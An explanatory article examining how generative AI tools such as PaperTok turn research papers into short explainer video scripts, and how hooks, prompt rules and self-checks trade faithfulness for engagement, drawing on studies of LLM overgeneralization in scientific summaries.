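# Accuracy and engagement when generative AI turns research papers into short explainer scripts

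## What has to survive when a paper becomes a 45-second script?

An explainer script is the text a narrator speaks in a short video, usually under a minute long, about one piece of research. A large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and writes in reply to instructions, can now draft such a script from a PDF of the paper. The draft opens with a hook, a line meant to win attention in the first two to five seconds, and then explains the finding in everyday words. Cristobal, Shin and colleagues (2026) describe one such tool in *PaperTok*. A researcher uploads a paper, and Google's Gemini model writes four scripts. The researcher picks one, edits it, and adds a generated voice and pictures. The University of Washington, where the team works, describes the product as a 45-second video.

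Most of the direct evidence on AI-written scripts comes from that one study. Most research on how LLMs handle scientific findings is about longer written summaries, and scripts may fail in different ways or at different rates.

### Who makes the scripts and who sees them

Cristobal and colleagues designed PaperTok for researchers, who often lack the time or skills to make videos about their own work, but other people make these videos too. Before building the tool, they interviewed eight producers of science videos, including university communications staff, independent creators on YouTube and TikTok, and a faculty member who had posted more than a hundred videos in a year. Several already used LLMs for background research. Two commercial services automate more of the process and take no input from the user while they make the video. SciSpace narrates a summary over the paper's own figures,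 and PDFtoBrainrot reads a slang-filled script over video game clips. Users of these services need not have written or read the paper. Publishers are interested as well. The Association for Computing Machinery added automatic AI summaries of papers to its digital library, to some backlash, though these are not video scripts.

The audience for short video is large and fairly young. Matsa (2026) reports in the Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* that a fifth of US adults regularly got news on TikTok in August 2026, up from 3% in 2020. The overall share did not change between 2025 and 2026, and among adults under 30 it fell from 43% to 39%. Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that 59% of US adults get news on social media at least sometimes. Across 48 markets, the Reuters Institute (2026) found that social media and video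 networks have overtaken both television news and publishers' own sites and apps as the most widely used way to get news.

*Public communication about science in 68 countries*, a survey of 71,922 people, found that social media are the most used source of science information in most of those countries. In the United Kingdom, 40% of people had come across science information on social media or YouTube in the previous two weeks, according to Ipsos' *Consumption of science*, a chapter of the 2025 Public Attitudes to Science survey. Among people aged 16 to 24, 59% had done so, and 31% had come across some on TikTok.

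How people watch matters here as well as how many. According to the Reuters Institute's *From broadcast news to streaming and platforms* (2026), 54% of TikTok's news users mostly meet news there while they are on the app for some other reason, and 55% of those who watch news videos on it watch ones under two minutes. Someone who did not go looking for a finding seems unlikely to open the paper behind it. Ipsos found that 74% of people trusted the latest science information they had come across on social media or YouTube, while 48% checked whether it was true. For about half of them, then, whatever a video leaves out stays out. (None of these surveys separates AI-written videos from the rest, so the figures give the size of the channel and say nothing about AI's share of it.)

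### The parts of a finding

In an invented example, researchers follow 240 night-shift nurses at two hospitals for eight weeks. Nurses who nap for twenty minutes during a shift make an average of eight errors on a reaction test at the end of it, and nurses who stay awake make nine. The nurses decide for themselves whether to nap. The researchers conclude that napping may help night-shift nurses stay alert and call for a trial.

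The main claim of this paper has five parts, and most empirical papers have some version of each. One is the population, which is nurses on night shifts rather than workers in general. Another is the comparison between napping and staying awake; a nap might seem less effective compared with a cup of coffee. A third is the size of the effect, which is one error in nine, or 11%.

The study's design must also survive, because it limits what anyone can conclude about cause. The nurses chose their own group, so the nappers may have differed from the start, perhaps by working on quieter wards. The study therefore shows an association, meaning that napping and fewer errors went together. To show that the naps caused the difference, the researchers would have had to assign naps at random or rule out the other explanations another way. The fifth part is how certain the authors are, which often depends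 on a single word. Here that word is "may", which is a hedge, a word or phrase that marks uncertainty.

Real findings contain many of these parts at once. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) describe a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The trial's conclusion specifies two weekly doses, a placebo for comparison, 26 weeks of treatment, and young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were taking certain other medicines. It also states that the drug had no effect on body mass index. The summary by LLaMA 3.3, one of the LLMs they tested, called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in such patients. The summary keeps the disease and the age group but drops the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks. It also calls the drug safe, which the quoted conclusion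 does not.

### How much room there is

PaperTok divides a script into eight scenes of 18 to 22 words, each six or seven seconds long. The full script is therefore 144 to 176 words and lasts 48 to 56 seconds, slightly over the nominal 45, even though the default voice speaks fast. Papers commonly run to several thousand words, and the *PaperTok* paper itself is 20 pages long. A script for an 8,000-word paper would be about a fiftieth of the paper's length.

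The space for the finding itself is much smaller. The hook takes one scene, the background two, the findings two, the relevance to everyday life two, and the closing one. This leaves 36 to 44 words for what the researchers found. One careful statement does fit:

> Among 240 night-shift nurses, those who napped made 11 percent fewer errors on a reaction test than those who stayed awake. But the nurses chose whether to nap, so the nap may not be the reason.

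That is 39 words, in scenes of 21 and 18, and it includes all five parts of the claim. So the word limit alone does not force a script to misstate a simple result. But the cautious second sentence takes up nearly half of the space for findings, and a writer who wants to hold viewers will be tempted to use those 18 words for something livelier. A second finding would have to go somewhere else or be cut. Technical results are harder to fit. The dulaglutide conclusion is 43 words in the original, which would fill both scenes and leave no room to explain what "glycaemic control" means.

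### Faithfulness, accuracy and engagement

A summary is faithful if it agrees with the paper, whether or not the paper is right, and accurate if it agrees with what the evidence supports. Most summaries that are one are also the other, but a summary can be either without being both. If the nap researchers had mixed up their two groups in a spreadsheet, the 39-word script would be entirely faithful but false.

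In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, an early study of AI summaries, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) examined one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One article covered the race for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. A model added "2016", which was correct but not in the article. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions if they were true and improved the summary. That seems too generous for a script about a single paper, because viewers will attribute whatever the narrator says to the paper.

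Perceived accuracy is how accurate people believe a summary to be, usually without checking the paper. Engagement is attention and interest, which researchers measure through ratings or behavior, such as whether people finish or share a video. Cristobal and colleagues asked viewers to rate engagement, accuracy, trustworthiness and completeness separately. An accuracy rating from a member of the public who has only watched the video measures perceived accuracy and should not replace a check against the paper. The engagement scores are also ratings, because the researchers did not release the videos and track what people did.

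A second script about the nap study might read: "Still making silly mistakes at work? Scientists have found a fix, and it takes twenty minutes. A nap sharpens your brain." Viewers might well prefer this to the careful version. They might also rate it as more accurate, because it sounds confident and mentions scientists. Its faithfulness is poor because it omits the nurses, the size of the effect and the authors' doubt, and presents an association as a cause. Yet if good trials elsewhere had shown that naps sharpen most people's attention, its last sentence would be roughly accurate. A single quality score would hide the differences between the script's appeal, perceived accuracy, faithfulness to the paper and actual accuracy.

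Tests define faithfulness differently. *Averaging Bias*, a 2026 paper on faithfulness ratings, instructs an LLM judge to count a sentence as faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. The more lenient rating guide in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) allows a sentence to omit some or all of the specific details, or use broader terms, as long as it keeps the original meaning. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) uses a scoring prompt that penalizes overgeneralized scope and misrepresented certainty.

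The strict rule still doesn't catch omissions. "Nurses who napped made fewer errors" passes because the paper supports every word, but a viewer would never learn that the nurses chose their own group. A script can therefore score high on faithfulness and still mislead, so it is worth asking whether the test behind any such score looked for omissions.

### How a finding goes wrong

The nap study can illustrate the main kinds of error.

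| What goes wrong | A line in the script | What the paper reports |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "The nappers also slept better at home." | The researchers did not measure sleep at home. |
| Omission | "Nurses who napped made fewer errors." | The gap was one error in nine, and the nurses chose whether to nap. |
| Overgeneralization | "People who napped at work made fewer errors." | Only night-shift nurses took part. |
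| Association turned into cause | "Napping cut the nurses' errors by 11%." | Napping and fewer errors went together. |
| Lost uncertainty | "Napping helps night-shift nurses stay alert." | Napping "may" help. |
| Description turned into advice | "Working nights? Take a nap." | The authors call for a trial and give no advice. |

One sentence can combine several of these. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) compares papers with human-written news reports and tweets, looking for changes in causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism (urgent or exaggerated language that plays on emotion). In its example, a paper links fathers' conversations with adolescents about weight to dieting and unhealthy weight control. The report changes fathers to parents and adolescents to kids, and it suggests that such talk could cause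 eating disorders. The word "could" makes the report less certain than the paper, but its claim is broader and causal. A script that hedges can therefore still overstate a finding.

Overgeneralization is easy to miss because it is often a matter of grammar. A generic is a present-tense statement about a whole category that gives no quantity, such as "statins reduce heart attacks". Peters and Chin-Yee note that "children like sweets" can refer to some, most or all children. They also count a change from past to present tense as a broadening. In one study, caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats, but a ChatGPT summary said that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The change of tense makes a result about the study's participants sound like a general fact about coffee.

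*Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople, scientists and two leading LLMs differ in how broadly they interpret such sentences, and warns that scientists who overlook this may encourage their audiences to overgeneralize. A researcher could approve a script without realizing that viewers will interpret its claims more broadly than intended.

### When simplification does no harm

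A 45-second script has to leave out nearly all of a paper, and most of those omissions are harmless. A script oversimplifies only when it omits something a reader needs to understand the finding correctly.

Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements are sometimes warranted, and that the public reasonably wants to know what a result means now and not just for the people in the sample. Broad statements are a problem when the evidence is too weak to support them, for instance because the sample was unrepresentative. Their study counted any claim broader than the original text as an overgeneralization, without examining whether the evidence supported it. The results therefore measure faithfulness to the text, and some of the summaries marked as overgeneralized may still have been accurate.

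A rough test is to put the missing detail back and ask whether a viewer would now believe or do something different. The name of the reaction test changes nothing, and the number of hospitals probably doesn't either. Learning that the nurses chose whether to nap changes a good deal. The importance of other details depends on who is watching. "Night-shift nurses" matters more to a truck driver wondering whether the result applies to truck drivers than to a nurse who works nights.

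Plain wording needs the same test. In its instructions to the LLM, PaperTok suggests replacing "cellular devices" with "your iPhone", which is harmless unless the paper compares phone brands. It also suggests replacing "The findings suggest" with "This means", which removes a hedge.

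## How does an AI system write the hook and the script?

Both substitutions are part of a longer set of instructions that PaperTok sends to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cristobal and colleagues describe the instructions in enough detail to work through them with a paper. But they did not test each rule separately, so readers can only infer a rule's effect on accuracy from its wording. The nap study is a convenient example for working through the instructions.

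### What the science communicators asked for

The rules came from the eight hour-long interviews. The team asked the producers how they made their videos, then showed them test videos about three award-winning papers on human-computer interaction. Each paper had three videos, one with a Gemini script and AI-generated clips, one from SciSpace and one from PDFtoBrainrot. The producers criticized the hooks, scripts and pictures, and rewrote some of the hooks.

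Much of their advice was about keeping viewers watching. The faculty member with more than a hundred TikTok videos said that "someone will decide in 2 seconds whether they're gonna keep watching it". The study did not test this estimate. Donghoon Shin, who co-led the project, speaks of "only a few seconds" in the University of Washington's account of the tool. Zou and Xu (2026) write that viewers decide from the cover image and the first three seconds. Their position paper, *After One-Click Video*, draws on the first author's years of making short videos.

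PaperTok's narrator speaks about three words a second, so a viewer hears roughly six words in two seconds. In the careful nap script, those words would be "Among 240 night-shift nurses, those who". If the two-second estimate is roughly right, many viewers decide whether to stay before they could hear any finding.

The producers thought those first words could correct a misconception, name a familiar annoyance such as being interrupted at work, or cause a "wait, what?" moment that the viewer wants resolved. One full-time creator liked "98% of Nigerians distrust police" simply because the number was so high. That kind of hook at least contains a result, but a viewer would need to know who was surveyed before believing it about a whole country.

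They also wanted the rest of the video to relate to viewers' own lives, to be short (one suggested 15 to 30 seconds, another two minutes at most), and to return at the end to its opening question. Some wanted the ending to tell viewers what they could do, but many papers don't give advice. Advice may not even be necessary for holding an audience. Cristobal and colleagues cite a study by Ben Rein of 150 videos from one neuroscience account on TikTok, where videos that summarized research did better than videos that offered advice, though one account is limited evidence.

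The team sorted this into four challenges: choosing what to communicate, winning attention, keeping it, and being credible while remaining engaging. Accuracy is not one of them. The producers mostly suggested signals of credibility, such as a human voice, a face in the first half second or a citation. None of these changes what the script claims, although a citation lets a suspicious viewer look up the paper.

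### From the PDF to four hooks

PaperTok first has the model extract four core findings that are concrete, relatable and have clear real-world impact. These criteria are reasonable for a general audience, but they select findings for their appeal rather than the strength of the evidence. The nap paper has one main finding, so to reach four, the model would have to promote side results that the researchers may have thought minor. The list would also omit the fact that the nurses chose whether to nap, because that is a limitation and not a finding, and Cristobal and colleagues mention no step that collects a study's limitations.

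The model then invents four story ideas, using tactics from the team's interviews: contradiction, surprise or irony, personal stakes, and curiosity. The tactics keep the model from writing a generic summary, but they can also distort different parts of the claim.

If a hook is meant to contradict a common belief and the paper doesn't discuss one, the model has to supply it. "You've been told that napping at work is lazy" makes a study of reaction errors sound as if it tested whether napping is lazy. Hooks about personal stakes tend to change who the claim is about. In PaperTok's example, "Will this replace YOUR job?", "you" is whoever is watching, and a nap hook in the same style would be about the viewer's mistakes instead of the nurses'. Aiming for surprise favors the paper's most unexpected result, which, other things being equal, is also the most likely to turn out wrong.

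Curiosity seems the safest angle for a hook, because the hook can hold back an answer without misstating it. PaperTok allows up to 15 words per hook, in conversational language without jargon. "What happened when 240 nurses could nap on the night shift?" is only 11 words long and keeps the study population. So overstatement comes more from the choice of angle than from the word limit.

### Statements become questions

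PaperTok also prompts the model to turn definite statements into questions, so that "AI causes X" becomes "Could AI cause X?". Cristobal and colleagues did this to reduce the risk of oversimplifying or misrepresenting the research, and because they expected a question to engage viewers by promising an answer.

The rule probably does some good, because a viewer who scrolls away after the hook has heard that something is possible, not that it is true. But the rule changes only how certain the claim sounds. "AI" still covers every kind of AI, and "cause" still refers to causation. If the paper found only an association, the question prompts viewers to think about an effect that the researchers never tested.

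PaperTok's closing scene, scene 8, has to answer the question that the hook raises in scene 1, so whether the rule works depends on that answer. The producers hoped for a different kind of ending from "Possibly, but this study can't tell," which is often the correct answer.

Some opening questions can't contradict the paper because they ask about the viewer's experience and suggest nothing about the result. For example, PaperTok's video about PaperTok opens with "Ever get overwhelmed reading a dense academic paper?"

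### A script for every hook

PaperTok writes four hooks first, then a complete eight-scene script for each. The team chose this order because a good opening followed by an unrelated story disappoints viewers. The account of the findings therefore has to fit the hook. If a hook overstates the result, the script must either keep the overstatement or use some of its roughly 150 words to correct it.

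The rewriting rules then have the model replace jargon with everyday words, break up complex sentences and swap abstract terms for concrete examples. The rule about questions makes the hook more tentative, but another rule makes the body more certain by changing "The findings suggest" to "This means". The model could still preserve the doubt by writing "This means a nap may help", and a careful model might often do so. But Cristobal and colleagues' example of how PaperTok turns a line of script into a picture uses the line "This means your phone is always listening", which has no hedge and makes a claim about every viewer's phone that hardly any study could support.

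The two findings scenes often use a vivid metaphor, which helps people understand but can introduce an explanation that the paper never gave. The script also gives as much space to the "so what?" as to the findings. This is a problem only when the paper has no obvious use, because the model then has to come up with one and can easily slip from description into advice.

Here are three lines of an invented nap script that obeys all of these rules:

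> Scene 1: "Could a twenty-minute nap at work stop your next mistake?"
>
> Scene 5: "This means a short nap keeps you sharp at work, like charging your phone before the battery runs out."
>
> Scene 8: "So, could a nap stop your next mistake? Yes. Take twenty minutes, close your eyes, and come back sharper."

This version omits the nurses, presents the association as a cause, and uses a battery comparison that suggests a mechanism nobody measured. The rules don't require these changes, but they do little to favor a faithful version. This closing scene would be faithful and satisfy the rules equally well: "So could a nap prevent mistakes? Maybe. These nurses chose to nap, so we need a trial to find out." It answers the question in 20 words, which is within the limit for a scene.

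PaperTok's default narration has "an influencer vibe with fast speech", which makes a hedge such as "may" easy to miss. The model also suggests a tone to go with this narration, such as an urgent, cautionary one for a paper on manipulative interface design. Users can rewrite the suggestion, but PaperTok keeps the fast speech when it merges their wording with the default.

### What the model checks and what it leaves to the researcher

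PaperTok has two automatic reviews. After writing the hooks, the model rates them all for engagement, relevance and emotional appeal, and the researcher sees only the top four. After writing a script, the model checks it against a list covering coherence, conversational quality, abrupt endings and leftover jargon. As Cristobal and colleagues describe them, neither review compares the text with the paper.

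The first review could make matters worse by filtering out careful hooks. Suppose the model writes eight hooks for the nap study, four careful and four overstated. If the overstated ones score higher for emotional appeal, the researcher will never see a careful one. Whether exaggeration does score higher is a separate question, and the answer may vary with the topic. The checklist has a milder version of the same problem. "Was associated with" could easily count as leftover jargon, and a script that agrees with its hook will do better on a coherence check than one that corrects it.

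So the user has to check the script against the paper. Cristobal and colleagues say their approach "relies on the video creator to verify the accuracy of the information". The technology news site GeekWire reports that PaperTok requires the user's approval at each phase and lets users edit down to individual words. An author of the nap paper would be well placed to check the script, because she already knows that the nurses chose their own group. In the team's trial, one researcher picked a less exciting hook because it came with the script that had all its facts right.

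Having the user approve each phase will probably work less well when the user didn't write the paper, a risk that Cristobal and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who has read only the abstract can approve every phase and still miss a limitation that appears later in the paper.

### Other ways to build the script

Cristobal and colleagues chose SciSpace and PDFtoBrainrot as comparisons because they sit at opposite ends of the range. SciSpace's scholarly style ought to preserve more hedges, though the producers doubted that anyone would watch. PDFtoBrainrot uses unrelated game footage to hold attention, so its script could in principle be careful, but slang such as "Skibidi bop" takes up words, and the test videos did not cite the paper.

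SciTalk, the system presented in *Stealing Creator's Workflow* (Park, Taneja and colleagues, 2025), divides the work among several LLM agents, each with one job and its own instructions. It uses GPT-4o to write a one-minute talk in four parts: an "Aggressive Hook" based on the source paper's "most striking or controversial finding", brief context, a teaser that hints at the method or result "without giving everything away", and a call to read the full paper.

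PaperTok scripts have to answer their hook, whereas SciTalk scripts deliberately leave something out. Leaving something out removes the pressure to end on a confident "yes", but it only works if viewers go on to read the paper. Those who don't are left with a provocative question about the most controversial result.

SciTalk's other distinctive feature is a feedback loop. A model that can process video scores each finished video, and a "reflection" agent then rewrites the instructions for the next attempt. Park and colleagues ran five rounds for each of nine papers. The scoring guide for scripts covers curiosity, clarity and whether the talk makes people want to see more, but the team used only curiosity to save computing time. The reflection agent's instructions mention accuracy, but the agent receives only the old instructions and the feedback, not the paper, so it cannot check for factual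 errors.

A separate evaluation agent scores the finished video for "scientific integrity", using a summary of the paper, but the system does not use those scores when it revises. The agent's ratings for content accuracy peaked in the third round and its ratings for engagement in the fourth. The two human raters, both from the team, generally preferred the videos from the first round. Their average score for the readability of on-screen text fell from 3.8 to 2.2 out of 5 over the rounds, and Park and colleagues suspect that longer scripts and denser subtitles were the cause. The test was small and the raters were not independent, but it suggests that repeated revision by a model may not make a video better in the ways people care about.

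In *Paper2Video*, Zhu, Lin and Shou (2025) describe a system that makes conference talks instead of social media videos and doesn't write a hook. An LLM turns the paper's source files into about ten slides on topics including the motivation, method, results and limitations. A second model then writes a formal, first-person narration of up to 50 words for each slide. The narration for the limitations slide can therefore be longer than the 44 words PaperTok allows for all the findings. Because the second model works from images of the slides, a mistake on a slide is likely to end up in the narration too.

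This format can include many caveats because its audience has already decided to listen. *AI for Auto-Research*, a 2026 survey, cites an argument by Mondal and colleagues that an effective talk teaches takeaways rather than just summarizing. That seems like the right goal for explainer scripts too, but takeaways tend to omit hedges and details about who was studied.

### Systems from 2026

Several research groups have since built systems that produce more formats at once. *ResearchStudio-Reel* (Dai, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) turns one PDF into a poster, a narrated talk and a blog article in two languages. It begins with a summary in nine fixed sections, each with its own spoken script. The sections include the problem, method, key result, headline numbers and takeaway, but there is no section for limitations.

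The system does more to keep facts accurate in the blog than in the video. Before drafting the blog, it builds an "evidence map" of the hook, main claims, numbers and limitations, which it uses for both the English and Chinese versions. If a fact such as the publication venue is missing, the system leaves it out instead of guessing. The video's release checks cover sound, subtitles, length and the timing of highlights, but they don't compare the narration with the paper. The blog's checks compare numbers between the two versions, so a wrong number that appears in both would pass.

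The same limit probably applies to *OmniPresent* (2026), which makes a poster, slides, a video and a web page from one paper and uses a loop to find and repair conflicts between them. If the shared plan changed "night-shift nurses" to "workers", all four formats would repeat the error without conflicting.

MINARD, the system in *Helping Figures Tell their Story! Paper-Grounded Video Generation Explaining Complex Scientific Figures* (2026), comes closer to checking against the source, because it retrieves relevant passages from a paper before writing narrated explanations of its figures. When its developers removed parts of the system, they found that retrieval contributed most to scientific faithfulness, while the planning and critic-and-revise steps mainly improved the order and coherence of the explanation. MINARD produces walkthroughs of figures rather than short scripts with hooks, but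 the result fits the suspicion that PaperTok's self-checks, which also concern coherence and style, do little to keep a script faithful.

In June 2026 Google added 60-second vertical videos to NotebookLM, its mass-market tool for working with one's own documents, according to The Decoder's *Google brings TikTok-style video shorts to NotebookLM*. Users choose their sources and set the focus with a prompt or a suggested topic before the video is made, according to Android Central's *Google thinks you’re too lazy to read your own notes*. PaperTok users instead make their main decision after the scripts are written, when they can compare the scripts with the paper. Google warns in *Generate Video Overviews in NotebookLM* that the videos may contain inaccuracies. Many users will want a video because they have not read the document, so they will be poorly placed to notice errors.

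The underlying models have improved too. In *Generate your own Cinematic Video Overviews in NotebookLM*, Aykroyd (2026) says that Google uses Gemini 3 for NotebookLM's longer "cinematic" videos and lets it choose the narrative. Gemini 3 is a later generation than PaperTok's model. A stronger model will probably misread papers less often and follow instructions more reliably, including an instruction to write "This means".

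Since September 2026, people have also made explainers by having Claude Opus 5.5 write a program that draws every frame. Zou and Xu describe a wave of these videos after the model's release, based on their own observations rather than platform data. They report that a five-minute science video used to take Zou's team five days. The team now makes three to five a day if Zou checks each one himself, and about twenty a day if it skips the quality checks and considers only how the video looks. By those figures, checking reduces output by at least three-quarters. A researcher making one video about her own paper can easily make time to check it, but a channel paid by the view has a strong reason not to.

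## Do AI summaries keep findings as the paper stated them?

The risk to a channel of skipping its checks depends on how often the model misstates a paper, but nobody has counted the errors in a large set of AI-written scripts. The fullest evidence on written summaries comes from Peters and Chin-Yee, who compared 4,900 of them with the original texts. None of these summaries had a hook, and the researchers checked only for conclusions that were broader in the summary than in the original.

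### How the study worked

They tested ten models. Four were in wide use when the study began in January 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 and Claude 2. They added six more in March 2025: ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. Of the summaries, 4,300 were of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from journals that cover many sciences, such as *Nature*. The other 600 were of 100 full-length medical articles reporting clinical studies.

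The researchers used three prompts. The simple one just asked for a summary. The systematic one told the model to "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", a phrase that had improved accuracy in earlier research. The accuracy prompt told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

Two coders then sorted the conclusions of every text, originals included, into broad and narrow. A conclusion was broad if it was a generic, reported a result in the present tense, or recommended something, as when "patients benefit from this therapy" becomes "doctors should recommend this therapy". A third coder, who did not know where each text came from, repeated the sorting for 100 texts and largely agreed.

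The dulaglutide summary has two of these features. The researchers wrote that the drug "was superior to placebo", which LLaMA 3.3 changed to "is an effective and safe treatment option". This changes the past tense to the present and turns a result about the young people in one trial into a generic claim about the drug. The summary also leaves out the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks, the patients' other medicines and the lack of any effect on body mass index, which would matter to a patient hoping to lose weight. "Effective" also sounds stronger than "superior to placebo", because a drug can beat a placebo by a small margin. These other changes have no code of their own, so a summary with all of them gets the same mark as one that changes only the tense.

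### Results by model

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had broad conclusions. The table gives the number of broad conclusions in each model's 100 summaries. A dash means the researchers did not try that combination.

| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 | 51 | – | – |
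| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89 | 76 | 93 |

The most quoted result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases. Those percentages come from subtracting the 20 abstracts with broad conclusions from each model's count in the table, so DeepSeek's 46 becomes 26% and LLaMA 3.3's 93 becomes 73%. Of the 80 abstracts with narrow conclusions, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 when given the simple prompt. Errors in the other direction were rare, and it narrowed only two of the 20 broad conclusions.

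Peters and Chin-Yee report that six of the ten models differed significantly from the abstracts and that no Claude model did. They recommend Claude for summarizing science on that basis. But ChatGPT-4.5, which is one of the six, produced 41 broad summaries, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is not, produced 40. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened 22 narrow conclusions and narrowed two broad ones, which is hard to attribute to chance. Only Claude 2 kept the total number of broad conclusions about the same as in the abstracts.

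They also conclude that newer models tend to do worse. This is clearly true of LLaMA, whose count rose from 51 to 89, and Claude's count rose with each version. OpenAI's models got worse up to ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than both ChatGPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. Three model families and a single DeepSeek model are weak evidence of a trend, too weak to extend to the models of late 2026.

The researchers suggest two possible causes of overgeneralization. Models may learn it from their training texts, since scientists overgeneralize too. Or the people who rate a model's answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. *Generics in science communication* suggests a third possible cause, that LLMs interpret the generics in a paper more broadly than its authors intended and write summaries that reflect the broader reading. The study did not test any of these explanations.

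### Reading the odds ratios

Most of the main results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an outcome are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. The abstracts had 20 broad conclusions and 80 narrow ones, so the odds of a broad one were 20/80, or 0.25. LLaMA 3.3's summaries had 89 broad conclusions and 11 narrow ones, so the odds were 89/11, or about 8.1. Dividing 8.1 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of about 32.

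But broad conclusions were only about 4.5 times as frequent in the summaries (89% versus 20%). An odds ratio is close to the ratio of frequencies when an outcome is rare, but the two diverge when it is common because odds rise steeply as a share approaches 100%.

The published odds ratio for LLaMA 3.3 is even higher, at 39, because it comes from a statistical model that also accounts for the prompt, the temperature and the fact that all the models summarized the same abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee write that the tendency increased to "39 times", but this figure is a ratio of odds, not of frequencies, since 39 times 20 summaries out of 100 would be 780 out of 100. For all ten models combined, the odds ratio is 2.

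### Temperature and the prompt that backfired

An LLM writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then choosing one, and the temperature setting controls how random that choice is. At zero the model nearly always chooses the most likely word, and at higher settings it chooses less likely words more often. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. If half of a model's summaries were broad at 0.7, about 19% would be broad at 0.

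This is a large effect for one setting, but many chat apps don't let users change that setting. Changing it generally requires API access. Someone building a script generator has that access and could try a low temperature for the findings scenes and a higher one for the hooks, where variety is useful, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The accuracy prompt made broad conclusions more likely than the simple prompt did (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), though the size of the effect is quite uncertain. The effect also varied a lot between models. DeepSeek's count of broad conclusions nearly doubled, from 46 to 87, while ChatGPT-4o's rose from 65 to 80. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with a drop from 31 to 24.

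Peters and Chin-Yee compare this result with the way people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. They present this as a guess and say that comparing models with people calls for caution. A simpler explanation is that the prompt never mentioned scope. A model could follow the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies" by getting every name and number right and still write "is effective" where the paper had "was effective". The result applies to one sentence of instructions, and other ways of asking for accuracy may work better. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the researchers suggest asking for the past tense instead, but they did not test this.

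### Expert summaries of the same articles

For the 100 full-length articles, the researchers also compared the LLM summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts briefly summarize new medical research for clinicians. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew broad conclusions, but the LLM summaries did. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the LLM summaries as in the expert summaries.

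The 4.85 is again an odds ratio. If 20% of the expert summaries were broad, it would put the LLM summaries at 55%, which is 2.7 times the expert rate, not five times. It is also an average, and the models differed widely. The regression results work out to an odds ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo at a temperature of 0.7, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

People overgeneralize too, as news coverage of this result shows. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings. But the comparison with experts covered 600 LLM summaries, none of them from Llama, and the researchers tested for something narrower than oversimplification.

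*Journal Watch* is also a demanding standard, because its writers and readers know the field and the readers don't need a lively version. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press offices have more reason to exaggerate, so the result should not be read as a comparison with all science writers.

### Is broader wording a mistake?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch accepts the counts but questions whether the counted cases are errors. He argues that an abstract is one of the most cautious parts of a paper, and that the same authors routinely go much further in the discussion section. Readers expect some of that interpretation in a summary.

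The study's examples partly support his point. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" fewer obesity-related cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed "was" to "is", which would mislead almost nobody. Another abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". That presents an association as a cause, and many women would act on it. The study counts each summary as one overgeneralization.

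The coding would also give odd results for the nap study, which concludes that napping may help night-shift nurses stay alert. This is a generic claim in the present tense. Coders would probably mark it as broad despite the hedge, because many of the claims they marked that way contained words such as "may" or "suggests". A script announcing that naps keep everyone sharp would then not count as an overgeneralization, because the paper's own claim was already broad. If the study had stated its conclusion in the past tense, "nurses who nap make fewer errors" would count as one. Most people would say it that way in a video, so many acceptable scripts for the public would fail this test.

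The same problem limits what the study can show outside medicine. Before any model summarized them, 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals already had broad conclusions, compared with 20 of the 100 medical abstracts. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo raised the medical count by 30 and the general science count by 3. LLaMA 2 lowered the general science count by 5. These models may broaden findings less in other sciences, or the coding may have missed the broadening because most of the conclusions were already coded as broad. The six newer models summarized only medical texts, so the study can't show how they would have done with papers on human-computer interaction, the field that supplied PaperTok's test videos.

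There seems to be no published reply to Grawitch, but Peters and Chin-Yee anticipate the objection in their paper. They argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get one with the same scope as the original, because the original researchers may have avoided a broader claim when they lacked evidence for it. Peters told Live Science that generalization can seem "benign, or even helpful" until it turns out to have changed the meaning of the research.

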